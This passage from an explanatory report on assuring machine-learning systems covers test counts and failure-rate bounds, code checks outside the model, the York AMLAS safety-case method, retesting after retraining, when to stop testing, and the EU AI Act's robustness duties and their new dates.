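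These rules don't show that the model predicts repayment well or treats groups fairly. The lender also has to compare predictions with outcomes for each group, but it knows the outcomes only for people who received loans. It may therefore have wrongly rejected some applicants without knowing it. The lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, though this would lead to some extra defaults. Because applicants gain from a wrong approval, the team should also test which facts they could misstate without supporting documents.

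For the language-model assistant, running 20 tests on each of the 200 combinations of task, language and user described earlier requires 4,000 tests. Even if all of them pass, the upper limit on the failure rate for any one combination is about 14%, so the team should add tests where a failure would do the most harm.

The developer can also enforce some requirements outside the model. Suppose the assistant must never issue a refund above €100 without an employee's approval. A few lines of ordinary code can check the amount and the approval before any payment goes out, and the team can test that code thoroughly or prove it correct. The guarantee holds even when an attacker fully controls the model's text, provided that every payment passes through the check.

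All five systems contain ordinary code that needs testing. Khlaaf and Ryan describe a static analysis, which examines code without running it, of the C and C++ code behind the object detector YOLO. It found memory leaks and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. Static analysis tools are well established, and a team can use them without understanding the model.

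### York's guidance on building a safety case

A list of test results doesn't explain why a system is safe enough to use. In industries such as nuclear power and air traffic control, developers make this argument in a safety case, which links each safety claim to evidence and states the conditions under which it holds. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adapted this practice to machine learning at the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the method's six stages:

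1. Define the system, its surroundings and the model's role in safety.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Collect suitable data and justify the choice.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each design decision.
5. Verify the model with tests and, where possible, formal proofs.
6. Check the model in the finished system and monitor it in use.

In the fifth stage, people working independently of the developers verify the model on data the developers haven't seen. They deliberately include many difficult cases, so the failure rate on this data, like the rate on tests chosen for uncertainty, is not an estimate of the failure rate in service.

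A team that relies on a formal proof also has to show that the proven property captures the real requirement, and that the mathematical model matches the actual network and its surroundings. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a road-sign detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5 on an artificial scale, so the team argues that the vehicle won't normally encounter thicker fog. This argument fails if the artificial scale doesn't match real fog.

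Researchers have applied the method to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, a wildfire alarm, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis and a system that diagnoses prostate cancer. During deployment, the team working on the prostate cancer system discovered a hazard it had missed at the design stage. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, an error that a test of the diagnosis alone would not catch.

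These applications show that teams can use the method, but not that it prevents more accidents than another process would. Paterson and colleagues say their further case studies will provide qualitative evidence. They also leave open how to define precise safety metrics, how to justify the choice of data, and how to check that the evidence stays valid while the system is in use.

The method mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents a version, AMLAS-RL, for models that learn by trial and error. Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models. Other researchers, including some at the UK's AI Security Institute, have drafted safety cases for advanced language models, such as arguments that a model isn't capable of carrying out a dangerous cyberattack. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises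 much of this work for departing from established practice by paying too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. The developer of an assistant can use the general structure, but has less experience to rely on than the developer of a braking system.

### What to rerun after each retraining

Under the York method, deployment checks are repeated whenever developers update the model. After retraining, developers can usually reuse specifications, metamorphic relations and threat models, as well as labels if the task hasn't changed, but earlier test results and proofs no longer apply.

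After each retraining, the team should rerun the labelled tests for each group or condition, the metamorphic tests and every case that exposed an earlier fault. It should also generate new adversarial examples, because the old ones were made for the old weights and may fail against a new model that is just as vulnerable. If new proofs take longer than the interval between updates, the team has to update less often, simplify the network or stop claiming that the model is verified.

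The team can reduce labelling with differential testing, which compares the outputs of two or more models on the same inputs. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 200 of 10,000 images. People label only those 200 and find that the new version is right on 120, the old one on 70 and neither on 10. The new version's accuracy on the whole set is therefore (120 − 70)/10,000 = 0.5 percentage points higher. The team can't detect errors that both versions share this way.

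Some changes, such as a new camera or a new country, require new tests even if the model is not retrained. Paterson and colleagues give the example of compressing a model to run on a vehicle's computer. Monitoring can help detect unplanned changes, such as a gradual shift in who applies for loans.

The team should also replace part of its test data from time to time. If it repeatedly picks the version that scores best on the same 5,000 images, the chosen version's score will tend to be too high, even if nobody trains on those images.

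### When to stop

Under the break-even condition, a team should stop testing when the next round is likely to cost more than it saves. Random testing has diminishing returns. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Another 3,000 without a failure lower it to about 1 in 2,000, but halving it again takes 6,000 more.

A completed proof of a property is a clear reason to stop work on it. An attack has no such end point, so the team should set the budget in advance and finish only after checking that the attack works on an undefended model. For metamorphic tests, a reasonable rule is to stop adding relations when several new ones in a row reveal only known faults. Reaching a coverage percentage is not a good reason to stop testing.

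A safety requirement overrides the calculation. If a detector has to miss fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000, the team can't declare it safe without the necessary tests, however expensive they are. It has to find the money, restrict where the vehicle drives or keep the detector off the road. If every round of testing reveals a new kind of serious fault, the team needs to redesign the system or limit what it can do instead of testing more.

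### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The law may require evidence even when the break-even condition doesn't justify it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their security measures must address adversarial examples and poisoned training data where appropriate.

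The article does not specify a testing method or a minimum score. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research. For now, providers have to justify their own measures, and a robustness figure without a threat model would be hard to defend.

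The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed these duties. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the previous date for stand-alone systems as 2 August 2026 and attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards. Stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 have to comply only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

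Among the five systems, Article 15 applies most clearly to the credit-scoring model. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so the December 2027 date applies. Cars and unmanned aircraft come under transport laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems in these products, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 15 isn't one of them. The transport laws may still impose similar duties on these products. A malware filter or a general assistant is not usually high-risk, but an assistant that screens job applicants would be.

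A lender that has to declare its model's accuracy should choose the metric carefully. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts nobody will default is 95% accurate. The lender could instead declare the share of defaults the model catches and the share of reliable borrowers it would reject, for each group and over a stated period.
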